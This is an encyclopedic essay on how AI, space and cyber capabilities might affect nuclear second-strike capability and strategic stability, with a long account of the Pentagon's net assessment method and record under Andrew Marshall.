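# Net assessment of emerging military technologies and nuclear deterrence

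## Nuclear deterrence and the ways new technology could weaken it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the state making it could still retaliate after an enemy had struck first. Since about 2010, a growing number of researchers at universities and think tanks have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI), anti-satellite weapons and attacks on computer networks could take that ability away, or at least make a government fear losing it. The danger may differ from one nuclear power to another, so some analysts want to study it through net assessment, a comparative, long-term diagnosis of how rivals' forces, organisations and plans would fare against each other.

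### The ability to strike second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation, Albert Wohlstetter challenged the assumption, held by most Western writers on the subject in the 1950s, that two states with nuclear bombs would deter each other automatically. A journalist had argued that nobody sane would attack even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter pointed out that the journalist had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. He put a bomber's chance of surviving an attack at about one in a million, even if each bomber were kept at a separate site in a shelter that could withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater.

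Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably through years of peace. In war, it has to survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. The attacker can look for the weakest point, and solving a problem at one hurdle may create one at another. For example, spreading bombers over many bases helps them survive but loosens control over them and makes accidents more likely.

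If a weapon has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and the chances are independent, it has a 59 per cent chance of clearing them all. If one of the five chances falls to 50 per cent, the total drops to 33 per cent. A state with 200 such weapons could still expect about 66 of them to destroy their targets. That number is reassuring only if the weapons fail separately, since a single broken communications link might hold back all 200.

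Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communication links, people and procedures that warns of attack and carries orders to nuclear forces. It has to pass on a genuine order under the worst conditions and stop everything else. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alert at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. Alarms spread across the region, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun. An officer there caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, retell the story from Scott Sagan's history of such accidents as a reminder that the causes can be mundane.

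Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. The threat of such an attack is enough to make a government move its weapons. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, which sharply raised the danger to bomber bases. The United States put five bases on higher alert and then dispersed aircraft from them, according to James Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013).

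### Stability in a crisis and over the years

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 why vulnerable forces are dangerous even when neither side wants a war. If striking first brings an advantage, each side has reason to fear that the other will do it, and that fear is itself a reason to strike first. Crisis stability is the absence of this pressure during a confrontation. China faced such pressure in October 1969, at the height of its border conflict with the Soviet Union, when Defence Minister Lin Biao believed a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent and ordered Chinese nuclear forces onto alert. Neither country launched a nuclear attack, but an alert can look like preparation for one, and Acton notes that dispersing mobile weapons raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. He also thinks a frightened government is more likely to use a few weapons to try to scare its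 opponent into backing down than to attempt an all-out disarming strike.

Fear of a first strike can also, over time, undermine arms-race stability, which is the absence of pressure to build more or new weapons in response to a rival's. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was content with a limited long-range force until early 1962, when he learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba and to a major build-up of long-range weapons. China's present expansion may be a similar case. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of mostly American specialists who thought that Beijing wants to cancel the American advantage in counterforce. The participants also acknowledged that China has never explained its aims, and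 that its motives could include status or a wish to deter intervention by conventional forces.

Acton treats the two kinds of instability as one phenomenon on different timescales, hours in one case and years in the other. Both concepts underlie deterrence stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival gains by striking first or feels pressed to do so. Most sources call this strategic stability, though some use that phrase more broadly for any absence of war, or even for friendly relations. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, rejected the narrow idea because it seemed to treat fear of being attacked as the main reason countries attack. Acton replies that the idea does not depend on that belief. He argues that political disputes bring states to the brink of war, and that the question is whether their weapons then make matters worse.

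### Why AI, space and cyber capabilities go together

Emerging technologies, as Trinkunas and Lin use the term, are new knowledge and tools that could improve military capabilities but may not yet be fully fielded by advanced armed forces. Official lists vary. NATO's *Innovation and technology* lists the seven areas that NATO leaders chose in 2019, which are data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies (such as very fast missiles) and space. By 2025 NATO had dropped data because it considered the field mature, and had added new materials, energy and communications networks, according to Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) includes directed-energy weapons such as lasers but leaves out space. Cyber capabilities appear on neither NATO's 2019 list nor the American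 one, and states have used them for years. The Stuxnet virus, for example, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010.

AI, space and cyber capabilities are often named together, though the grouping does not come from any official catalogue. Brad Roberts (2021), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, identified these three as the chief technologies in the recent literature. A practical reason for grouping them is that they are used in the same systems. Satellites watch for missile launches and relay messages, computer networks carry data and orders, and AI can sort the data faster than human analysts. The same combination could help an attacker find an opponent's weapons and then blind or cut off the people who control them. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, sees new routes to nuclear use in this convergence and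 in the growing contact between nuclear and non-nuclear forces.

New technology could make some of Wohlstetter's hurdles harder to clear. AI-assisted surveillance, combined with stealthy drones and very fast missiles, might expose the mobile launchers and submarines that states rely on to survive a first strike. A cyber attack might cut commanders off from their forces or feed them false information. Trinkunas and Lin add that an attacker who can do either of these things without nuclear weapons may be more tempted to attack, betting that the victim will hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. Governments can make retaliation more certain by planning to launch on warning or by letting field commanders fire without further orders, but these precautions also make a mistaken launch more likely.

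Another risk is entanglement, in which nuclear and non-nuclear forces share satellites, networks or bases. A state that disables a satellite to hinder its enemy's conventional operations may also disable part of the enemy's nuclear warning system, and the enemy cannot easily tell which effect the attacker intended.

Defenders can also use new technology. Trinkunas and Lin are pessimistic about the short and medium term, but they suggest that states could fool surveillance systems, corrupt the data on which an enemy trains its AI, or replace a few large satellites with many small ones. They cite, for example, the protesters in Hong Kong who dazzled street cameras with hand-held lasers in 2019. This example shows that people can defeat a sensor, but it is weak evidence that a missile brigade could hide from a great power's satellites for the length of a crisis.

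### The state of the field in 2021

Roberts wrote his review for the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. It covers English-language work from American and European universities and think tanks up to the end of 2020. One catalogue alone held nearly 300 items. Roberts selected from this literature, extracted its main propositions and sorted them by phase of conflict. Where he found no published argument on a point, he sometimes used discussions from his centre's workshops.

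| Phase | What the technologies might affect, in Roberts's scheme |
|---|---|
| Peacetime | Gaining new advantages; willingness to accept mutual restraint; checking compliance with treaties; alliances |
| Crisis | Reading the adversary's course of action; consulting and deliberating; signalling; combining operations for strategic effect |
| War | The start of war; the value of pre-emption; control of the fighting; incentives to use nuclear weapons; restoring deterrence; ending the war |

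War had received most of the attention and peacetime rivalry the least. Roberts's main finding was that "essentially every hypothesis" about disruption had prompted a counter-hypothesis, and that the disputes might be hard to settle because there was so little real data.

Better sensors and targeting could make a pre-emptive first strike more attractive, because it would be more likely to succeed. But better protection of forces could make success less likely, and a state that attacks satellites or networks must still expect retaliation against its own.

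Roberts contrasted Keir Lieber and Daryl Press with Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson on the survival of nuclear forces. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that accurate missiles had largely defeated hardened shelters and that remote sensing was eroding concealment. Loss and Johnson, responding in 2019 to fears about AI in particular, argued that AI has inherent limits and would bring modest improvements at most. The two arguments partly address different questions, because forces can become much easier to find, as Lieber and Press say, while a disarming strike remains too risky to try.

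New technology could make nuclear use during a conventional war more or less likely. Entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share systems, could draw nuclear forces into the fighting. Cyber operations and other non-nuclear options could give a leader an alternative to using a nuclear weapon. Both effects can occur in the same war, depending on the target. A cyber attack on a port can be an alternative to escalation, but an attack on a warning satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces could itself be escalatory.

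The quotations Roberts chose suggest that these disagreements are often not between rival camps. Both of his examples on pre-emption come from the summary of a single 2018 workshop. On how wars begin, he quoted the same 2019 article by Michael Horowitz both for the danger that machine-speed weapons pose in a crisis and for the view that AI will have only a modest effect on war between states. Much of the disagreement is about the circumstances in which these effects would occur and how large they would be, which makes it easier to resolve than a plain contradiction.

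The finding also needs the qualifier "essentially" because Roberts recorded no optimistic proposition under two of the fourteen headings, consultation in a crisis and the ending of wars. On consultation, he listed only the loss of time and clarity and a growing reliance on autonomous systems. Trinkunas and Lin have since partly answered these concerns by arguing that satellite surveillance can give leaders more time to understand what is happening.

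Roberts complained that most studies took one technology at a time, although a planner has to cope with all of them at once, along with the rest of a military crisis. Many studies assumed from the start that a technology was disruptive, and therefore dangerous, when that should have been a conclusion of the analysis. They rarely explained what stability requires or acknowledged that a disruptive technology may benefit those who handle it well. They were also vague about dates, and the future looks unmanageable if technologies that will mature at different times are treated as arriving together. States were already using cyber weapons in 2020, for example, when Katarzyna Kubiak, whose work was included in the review, judged that quantum sensors would not make the oceans transparent in the short or medium term.

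He thought this was the flaw in the most pessimistic scenario that could be drawn from the literature, in which everything goes wrong at about the same time. He was almost as skeptical of the optimistic scenario, in which the great powers see the risks and choose restraint. He thought no power could hold back if doing so left it badly exposed. He expected the new technologies to aggravate crises but thought they would probably have only a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold, since nothing in prospect was likely to eliminate an enemy's ability to retaliate.

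That last step is open to doubt because Schelling's mechanism does not require complete success. A government may feel pressed to act early if it fears losing most of its weapons, or its means of commanding them.

Later work has not settled the argument. *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), which came from a joint project that Roberts's review was meant to inform, again found that the technologies could worsen escalation in some scenarios and encourage restraint in others. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Weapons of mass destruction* repeats the complaint about narrowness, describing research on nuclear weapons and new technologies as concentrated on AI in command systems at the expense of wider trends.

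Roberts ended with seven possible next steps, among them war games to test competing hypotheses and a survey of the Russian and Chinese literature he had left out. The last was a net assessment of how competition in these technologies affects each major power: "who is running more risk, who less, and why?" It would compare the powers' capacity to develop the technologies, use them militarily, tolerate failures along the way, and accept risk.

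This question is more useful than asking whether better sensors are good or bad for stability, because the rivals differ. According to Arroyo and colleagues, the United States keeps forces for counterforce while Russia and China do not, so better ways of finding mobile launchers should worry Russia and China more. American forces depend heavily on satellites that could not survive a sustained attack. These observations come from a workshop that Roberts's centre held in December 2025 on the balance among the three powers. The participants found a net assessment of that balance "inherently difficult to construct" and preferred to judge trends. They mainly asked whether the United States was gaining or losing advantage, but a country can gain advantage over its rivals while the risk of nuclear war rises for all of them.

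## What net assessment is and how it differs from other defence analysis

Andrew Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, argued that a country has military power only in relation to another country or alliance. He was then an analyst at RAND and later directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. He thought a useful estimate would describe how one side's forces could deal with the other's in a range of contingencies, but most published estimates listed soldiers, ships and aircraft instead. Marshall called this "an evasion of the problem" because such lists leave out geography, bases and supply, and lead readers to expect equal forces to have equal power. In 1940, for example, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were larger overall than its own.

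Counting forces is a reasonable place to start. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) notes that the Germans outnumbered the Allies in the sector where they broke through, and that the larger force has won most wars between states. But a count does not show how a particular war would go.

Marshall defined net assessment in a later memo, *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*, written while he worked for the National Security Council. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) dates the memo to August 1972, while Skypek dates it to April 1973. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, quotes its main passage, which describes "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. The comparison covers how each side fights, trains and supplies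 its forces, and how well its weapons work in different environments. It also covers how each side designs and buys weapons, since this affects what the next generation will cost and when it will arrive. Marshall wanted the comparison to show where each side was efficient or wasteful, and where it had a comparative advantage.

Skypek drew on declassified papers and interviews to turn this into a more general definition. He describes net assessment as a multidisciplinary, comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking approach to studying long political and military competitions between states. In his view, it differs from other defence analysis because analysts study both sides' capabilities together and diagnose the situation without prescribing a policy.

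In *Net Assessment*, a guide for military officers, Bracken (2006) traces the word "net" to accounting. A firm subtracts costs from revenue to find its net profit, and a net assessor similarly weighs the opponent's actions against those of their own side. The LessWrong post takes "net" to mean comprehensive. Bracken's explanation fits the practice better, because even the most thorough study of one side would not be a net assessment.

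Bracken gives an example of what happens when nobody brings the two sides together. In the 1950s, RAND analysts overestimated the Soviet bomber threat because they did not know that the bombers' engines tended to fail over the Arctic. A few intelligence officials knew, but secrecy rules prevented them from telling RAND. Readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, so they misjudged how much risk the United States faced.

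### Bombers, air defences and a circular ranking

Marshall noticed that military planners tended to copy their opponents. If the other side bought bombers, they bought more bombers, even though air defences might have been a better response. He called this the "symmetry syndrome", though he admitted that he was exaggerating a tendency. Copying spared planners the difficult work of calculating how a war would turn out, and it left military leaders free to protect their budgets and their officers' careers in peacetime.

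He saw the same habit in arms control. At a conference on surprise attack in 1958, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates considered ground forces in Central Europe the main danger. The West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor its ground forces in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed this. Instead, each side tried to persuade the other that its view of modern war was correct.

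A hypothetical example shows what counting bombers alone can miss. Country X has 100 bombers and air defences that would stop 10 per cent of attacking aircraft. Country Y has 60 bombers and air defences that would stop 60 per cent. If both sides launched everything, X would get 40 bombers through and Y would get 54 through, so the side with fewer bombers would do more damage. If Y struck first and destroyed half of X's bombers on the ground, X would get 20 through.

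X could buy 50 more bombers, and 20 of them would get through if they all survived on the ground. But they would not stop any of Y's aircraft in the air. If X instead improved its air defences to stop half of all attackers, 30 of Y's bombers would get through instead of 54. Air defence is a countermeasure, which means it reduces the effect of a rival's capability. Whether X should prefer it depends on what X wants. If X only wants to deter an attack, 20 nuclear-armed bombers reaching their targets may already be enough, even though Y would get many more through.

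Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. Suppose A has spent its money on bombers, B on a surface fleet, and C on a large army with good air defences. A and C share a land border. B lies across the sea from both, and C depends on imported food.

| War | What decides it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
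| A against B | A's bombers sink B's fleet before it reaches A's coast | A |
| B against C | B's fleet blockades C from beyond the range of C's weapons | B |
| C against A | C's air defences stop A's bombers, and its army crosses the border | C |

No single score for each country can reproduce these results. A would have to score higher than B, and B higher than C, so A would also have to score higher than C, but C defeats A. Each result also depends on the scenario, since a mountain range between A and C might stop C's army from reaching A. A net assessment can handle this case because it describes how two rivals would fare against each other in stated circumstances, rather than assigning each a quantity of power.

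The example shows that such circles are possible, but not that they are common. Marshall wrote only that it was "not even clear" that power is transitive. Schmid and colleagues state that net assessments do not produce transitive results, which is too strong if they mean never. Still, an analyst who has compared the United States with Russia and Russia with China has to compare the United States with China separately. Alliances are also hard to assess, because members' forces may duplicate each other and their governments may want different things. Marshall thought that predicting how alliances would behave in war was far beyond what analysts could do.

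### Six principles

Schmid and colleagues, who were adapting net assessment to technology for the Pentagon, identified six principles in the work of Marshall and his office:

1. Military power depends on the scenario.
2. The countries under study are competing.
3. States, armed forces and defence industries are not single, fully rational actors.
4. Analysts draw on many disciplines.
5. The result is a diagnosis, not a recommendation.
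6. The competition consists of many moves over time.

Distance is one reason power depends on the scenario. Marshall described an attempt to map how far from home the United States and China could each keep a given number of military units supplied with existing transport. The lines where the two countries could support equal forces lay well inside Asia, even in places as difficult as India's northern border. Counting each country's divisions would not have shown that the United States could supply forces there better than many people assumed.

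Because the countries are competing, an improvement in one country's forces means little on its own. Marshall objected to statements that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960, because other countries' forces had grown too. Schmid and colleagues use "competition" for any contest in which rivals pursue something scarce, such as influence, without cooperating. Spevacek's *Net Assessment*, an overview for the American aid agency USAID, describes the contests that analysts study as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The LessWrong post disputes this because the same diagnosis could help rivals find limits that benefit both. Nuclear deterrence fits the post's view better, because both sides would lose a nuclear war.

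The third principle came from Marshall's work with his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus on how Soviet forces had developed since 1945. The record did not support other analysts' usual assumption that Soviet leaders had chosen a doctrine and then bought the weapons it required. Under Stalin, writing on doctrine stagnated in the military journals, yet the Soviet Union began its nuclear weapons and missile programmes and put a new emphasis on air defence. After Stalin's death, officers debated doctrine a great deal while their forces changed little. Marshall suspected that a Soviet tank marshal who argued against relying on missiles was mainly speaking for the tank forces.

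Marshall thought studies of business firms could help explain such behaviour. Leaders often choose from the few options their subordinates put forward, and they may take the first that seems good enough. Organisations also avoid uncertainty and draw sweeping lessons from a single good or bad experience.

Ignoring these habits can make a forecast wrong. According to the LessWrong post, RAND analysts expected the Soviet Union to base its bombers deep inland along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where they would be harder to attack. They did not allow for the possibility that it would keep using exposed runways near its borders, which it had built for shorter-range aircraft. The post also cautions that knowledge of a rival's bureaucracy soon loses its value if the rival adapts quickly.

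Analysts use many disciplines because each helps answer different questions, and none has to appear in every assessment. Economics can help them estimate how long a country can sustain its spending, while organisational theory can help explain why it keeps buying the wrong weapon.

Net assessment favours diagnosis over recommendation because Marshall feared that analysts who set out to recommend a policy would distort the evidence. The government accepted this view in 1973, when Henry Kissinger announced a programme of national net assessments on President Nixon's behalf in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. The programme was based on a paper that described the assessments' primary role as diagnosis.

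Diagnosis is not neutral, though, because an analyst has to know whose goals something would serve before calling it an opportunity. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that they take the US perspective. The Strategy Bridge's *The Department of Defense Needs to Relearn the (Almost) Lost Art* (2020) recommends net assessment as a way to find strengths that America can use against its adversaries' vulnerabilities. A Russian analyst could accept every fact in such a study and still list different opportunities.

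Many important changes are too slow to show up in the news or in a single presidential term. Bracken pointed out in 2006 that China had gone from almost no missiles facing Taiwan to more than 800 in twenty years. The change in any one year had been small. But Marshall warned in 1966 that forecasting more than about four or five years ahead required an understanding of military organisations that nobody yet had. Skypek says that scenarios in net assessments look twenty to twenty-five years ahead, which is compatible with Marshall's warning only if readers treat them as possible futures and not as forecasts.

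Bracken summarises the method in six "perspectives", which overlap with these six principles but separately cover asymmetries and important problems that everyone has neglected. Schmid and colleagues deal with asymmetries mainly under the first principle, where they explain why analysts should not compare like with like.

### The steps of an assessment

Skypek bases his outline for a net assessment on trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios, and he leaves their order to the analyst. But some steps depend on others. For example, an analyst has to choose a competition before choosing useful trends, and find an asymmetry before testing it in a scenario.

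Choosing the competition means deciding who the rivals are and what they are competing over. A geographical assessment covers a region such as Northeast Asia, while a functional one covers an area such as naval or nuclear forces. The analyst also has to decide how broad to be. CIA's *What Role Should Intelligence Play in US-Soviet Net Assessments?* (1977), a memo for the agency's new director, distinguishes four levels:

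| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| One weapon against another | The range at which a Soviet anti-aircraft missile could engage a B-52 bomber |
| One force against another | How well Soviet missiles could destroy American missile silos |
| The whole military balance | The damage each side could do to the other in a nuclear war ten years ahead |
| National power as a whole | All military and non-military strengths, including how each side perceives them |

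The memo notes that analysts tended to be less rigorous and less explicit at the higher levels. This is a problem for anyone studying nuclear deterrence. Analysts can calculate a missile's range fairly precisely, but whether a government could still retaliate depends on many weapons, as well as on warning, communications and decisions.

The next step is to find trends that could change the balance. Skypek imagines a country, Green, that buys new combat aircraft for a decade but cannot afford precision weapons for them. When its economy improves and it buys the weapons, its position against its neighbour Orange could change quickly. An analyst might foresee the change by following Green's budget and choice of weapons, but not by counting aircraft alone. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) set terms for the first national net assessment that included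 the cost to each superpower of producing and maintaining comparable forces, as well as the forces themselves.

An asymmetry is a difference between rivals in forces, geography, doctrine, organisation or goals that affects how they would fare against each other. Skypek uses the word more narrowly, for areas of comparative advantage, such as when one side is stronger in the air and the other on land and at sea. Differences in method can matter as much as differences in equipment. Bracken recalls that in the 1970s General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which worked much as it did, and overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which managed production and inventory differently and later took its customers. Andrew May of the Office of Net Assessment, quoted in a book review from the U.S. Space Force, says that doctrine and training may matter as much as weapons in armed forces.

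The analyst also has to work out how each side judges the balance. Skypek quotes a 1982 article in which Marshall warned that Soviet analysts probably used different scenarios, objectives and measures from American ones. This matters especially for deterrence, because an opponent decides whether to attack based on its own calculations, however poor they seem to outsiders. Those calculations can also be out of date. Bracken recounts that in the summer of 1941, the journalist John Gunther interviewed leaders in six countries and concluded that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Within months, Japan had shown that it was not. An assessment should therefore describe both the balance and, separately, what each government believes about it.

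Analysts use scenarios to judge whether the trends and asymmetries would matter in a conflict. For Marshall, a contingency included a place, an account of how the war started and assumptions about the technology available. Analysts often explore a contingency through a wargame in which a Blue team plays the home side, a Red team plays the opponent and a Control team referees. Forces that do well in one contingency may do badly in another, so Marshall suggested weighting the results by how likely each contingency is and how important it is to do well in it. He acknowledged that the weights would be subjective.

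The last step is to describe the opportunities and the remaining uncertainties. Skypek reports four questions that Marshall thought a net assessment should answer for senior officials: whether the country has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what is causing it. Skypek's outline also includes the effects of other countries and alliances, and a list of questions that need more work. In the invented case of X and Y, an assessor might report that Y's advantage depends mainly on its air defences, that the 60 per cent estimate could be wrong, and that the result would change if X could protect its bombers on the ground, but would not tell X how many interceptors to buy.

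### Other kinds of analysis

Net assessors borrow from most other kinds of defence analysis, so they differ from other analysts mainly in the questions they try to answer. The example of bombers and air defences makes these questions easier to compare.

| Kind of analysis | Question about the bombers |
|---|---|
| Counting weapons | How many bombers and anti-aircraft missiles does each side have? |
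| Systems analysis | Which mix of weapons would destroy a given set of targets at the lowest cost? |
| Game theory | What should each side choose, given its aims and what the other may choose? |
| Intelligence estimate | What air defences does the opponent have, and what will it build next? |
| Wargaming | What might commanders do if the bombers were on their way? |
| Risk assessment | How likely is an attack, and how much harm would it do? |
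| Net assessment | How is the long contest between these bombers and air defences going, and why? |

Systems analysis is closer to net assessment than later accounts suggest. Robert McNamara used it extensively as defence secretary in the 1960s to choose between weapons. In 1966, Marshall considered such studies the most sophisticated available estimates of military power, because analysts worked out how each possible force would perform in particular wars. But he noted that the calculations usually assumed both sides would handle their forces equally well, while real wars are full of error and bad doctrine.

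Bracken adds that such studies rarely took account of bureaucracy. Politically influential Soviet design bureaus received more than their share of the money, and analysts who treated every Soviet weapon as part of an efficient plan misread Soviet strategy. He still sees a use for calculation, and admires a two-hour study of British fighter losses in 1940 that helped persuade the government not to reinforce its army in France. He recommends simple models and careful thought about what they mean.

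Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Schmid and colleagues think it suits problems in which analysts can specify the important factors precisely. Bracken says it has never been very useful in net assessment. His judgement is too dismissive for nuclear deterrence, because Schelling's account of crisis stability is a game-theoretic argument. But analysts cannot learn from such an argument how frightened a particular government is, or whether its forces could carry out a first strike.

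An intelligence estimate concerns the other side. The CIA memo explains that American analysts had to know something about their own country's forces to judge Soviet ones, but avoided examining American options because this would have drawn them into policymaking. They also lacked access to some American war plans. Presidential advisers complained that some estimates looked like net assessments but rested on only a partial study of the American side. The obstacle was political and practical and had little to do with technique, since the CIA openly compared the forces and options of pairs of foreign countries such as India and Pakistan.

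Net assessors use wargames, but these can mislead when used alone. RAND ran a planning game called SAFE in which players designed the forces of the two superpowers. Even with limits on how they could divide their budgets, the players scrapped old weapons too quickly and produced forces more efficient than real ones. Marshall concluded that they had behaved like single decision makers with one clear purpose, while real armed forces keep obsolete equipment and live with compromises from earlier years. A planning game may therefore exaggerate how fast a rival would adopt a new technology.

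A risk assessment estimates how likely an event is and how much harm it would cause, whereas a net assessment need not contain any probabilities. For example, a net assessment might find that Y's air defences are improving faster than X's bombers. This finding does not show how likely a war is, because the likelihood also depends on political disputes and on what each side wants, but it may give a risk analyst a reason to revise an estimate.

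### Whether it is really a method

The variety of tools has led critics to ask whether net assessment is a method at all. In September 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, opposed a joint study by several departments, partly because no well-understood methodology existed. The following March, in *Program for National Net Assessment*, Kissinger (1973) asked a group from several departments to define the process and discuss suitable methods. A memo released with the order shows that Marshall expected little from the exercise, which he called a "ploy" to involve the main departments before asking them for real studies. The group's paper endorsed the analytical tools the government already used.

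Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in May 1973 that the concept of net assessment was still ill-defined, though he also had an institutional reason to object, since he thought civilians should not assess military matters. More than four decades later, Lopez Arellano (2017), in *Net Assessment*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, found no established framework or step-by-step explanation of the work. He proposed six steps for building the capacity to do it, from finding a leader to keeping in contact with decision makers. These steps would help to set up an office, but neither they nor his separate list of twelve aspects to consider gives analysts a procedure for reaching a conclusion.

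Bracken replies that net assessment is a practice, neither an art nor a science. A business manager uses accounting, marketing and forecasting, and can get better at each without having a formula for running a company. Net assessors can likewise learn to notice asymmetries, take account of bureaucracy, or ask where current trends will lead if nobody acts. He also compares them to investors, some of whom make much more money than others from the same public information.

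The comparison with managers is convincing, since people learn many useful skills without a fixed procedure. But investors can regularly, if imperfectly, test their skill by their profits, while net assessors often study wars that may never happen, on timescales of decades, in reports that remain secret. Net assessors can improve with practice only if they find out when they were wrong, and Bracken does not explain how they would.

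Other analysts can at least check the parts of an assessment. In a 1974 memo that the Department of Defense has since declassified, Marshall reviewed a net assessment of naval forces. He agreed with its main message but called its measures "still rather crude" and questioned the assumptions behind major naval studies. He could do this because the measures and assumptions were written down. The LessWrong post acknowledges that complicated scenarios make net assessments hard to vet. Judgements about a rival's thinking are also harder to check than a count of ships. Assessors can make an assessment easier to test by stating which contingencies it covers, where its figures come from and what evidence would change its conclusion.

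## The Pentagon's net assessments and what their record shows

The Office of Net Assessment opened inside the Pentagon in 1973, after an agreement between Henry Kissinger and Defence Secretary James Schlesinger. Marshall ran it with a staff of about a dozen. Krepinevich writes in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, an April 2025 defence of the office, that Marshall sent assessments straight to senior officials so that the rest of the bureaucracy could not block or soften them. Krepinevich once worked in the office and is the main source for several of its claimed successes.

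Most of the office's assessments remain classified, so outsiders have to judge its record from a few released papers, memos by officials who read the rest, and accounts by people who worked with Marshall. The method was also hard to separate from Marshall himself. Foreign Affairs' *Measures of Power* (2019) reports that many people defined net assessment as "what Andy Marshall does".

### Comparing nuclear forces

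In the mid-1960s the United States led the Soviet Union by a wide margin on every simple count of long-range nuclear forces, so it hardly mattered which count an analyst used. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had reached rough parity. *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance*, a declassified American study of these years, adds that new technology in both arsenals had made the balance harder to assess. Many missiles, for example, now carried several warheads each, so the side with fewer missiles could have more warheads.

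A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Country A has 1,000 missiles, each with a single one-megaton warhead. Country B has 600 missiles, each with three warheads of 0.2 megatons. A first strike by B would destroy 80 per cent of A's missiles, while a first strike by A would destroy only 30 per cent of B's, because many of B's are on submarines. All of A's surviving crews would receive an order to retaliate, but only a tenth of B's would.

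| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,000 | 600 |
| Warheads | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Total explosive power (megatons) | 1,000 | 360 |
| Warheads left after the other side strikes first | 200 | 1,260 |
| Surviving warheads whose crews receive an order | 200 | 126 |

A leads in missiles, explosive power and warheads it could use in retaliation, while B leads in total and surviving warheads. The last row matters most for second-strike capability, and B does not need to match A there. The prospect of 126 nuclear explosions might be enough to deter A, although B's government could still worry about how much depends on its communications.

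In 1977 the Carter administration carried out a broad net assessment of East–West relations, led by the National Security Council staff rather than Marshall's office. It judged the two sides' forces roughly equivalent but found the trends unfavourable to the United States in every category. Whether those trends would continue depended partly on how long the Soviet Union could afford its military spending, which Marshall's office studied separately.

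### Command, control and communications

Analysts cannot count the orders that would get through in a nuclear war the way they count missiles from satellite photographs. In 1976 congressional committees asked the Pentagon for a net assessment of American and Soviet command, control and communications, with yearly updates. Marshall's office produced a long first report in July 1977 and a second in January 1978, and had drafted a third by the end of that year. *Memorandum From Fritz Ermarth of the National Security Council Staff* reviewed the results for Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

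Besides equipment, the reports compared the priority each side gave to command systems, the role of those systems in its strategy, and how it managed them. The office largely agreed with the common view that the Soviet Union had built a sturdier and longer-lasting system at every level of its forces. But it also noted weak points in the physical network and the Soviet habit of concentrating decisions at the top. The United States had better communications technology, an extensive civilian network to fall back on and a more decentralised style of command.

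Ermarth thought this work "usefully stood apart from the crowd". It also prompted several American military commands to study how they could attack an enemy's command system. Such a finding can help one side compete but also make deterrence less stable. If Soviet leaders had believed that a few early strikes could cut them off from their missiles, their centralised system would have given them a reason to fire first. Ermarth did not discuss this danger or make clear in his memo whether the commands had nuclear forces or ordinary battlefield headquarters in mind.

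He was more troubled that nobody had made a comprehensive attempt to work out in operational detail how either system would perform in a major nuclear war if the enemy attacked it. Most calculations of nuclear exchanges deliberately ignored such attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff included them when they tested the American war plan against an imagined Soviet one, but many critics thought the attacks had unrealistically little effect on how the forces then performed. As Ermarth put it, "the go-code still gets out". Brzezinski wrote "we need this" in the margin.

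After two full reports, the office had described both systems without showing which would keep working. Marshall's method requires analysts to test an asymmetry in a scenario, so by his own standard the assessment was unfinished. He seems to have known this, since Ermarth named him as a leading source of complaints inside the Pentagon about the quality of such analysis. Simple calculations either played down American weaknesses or exaggerated them, depending on the analyst's prejudices.

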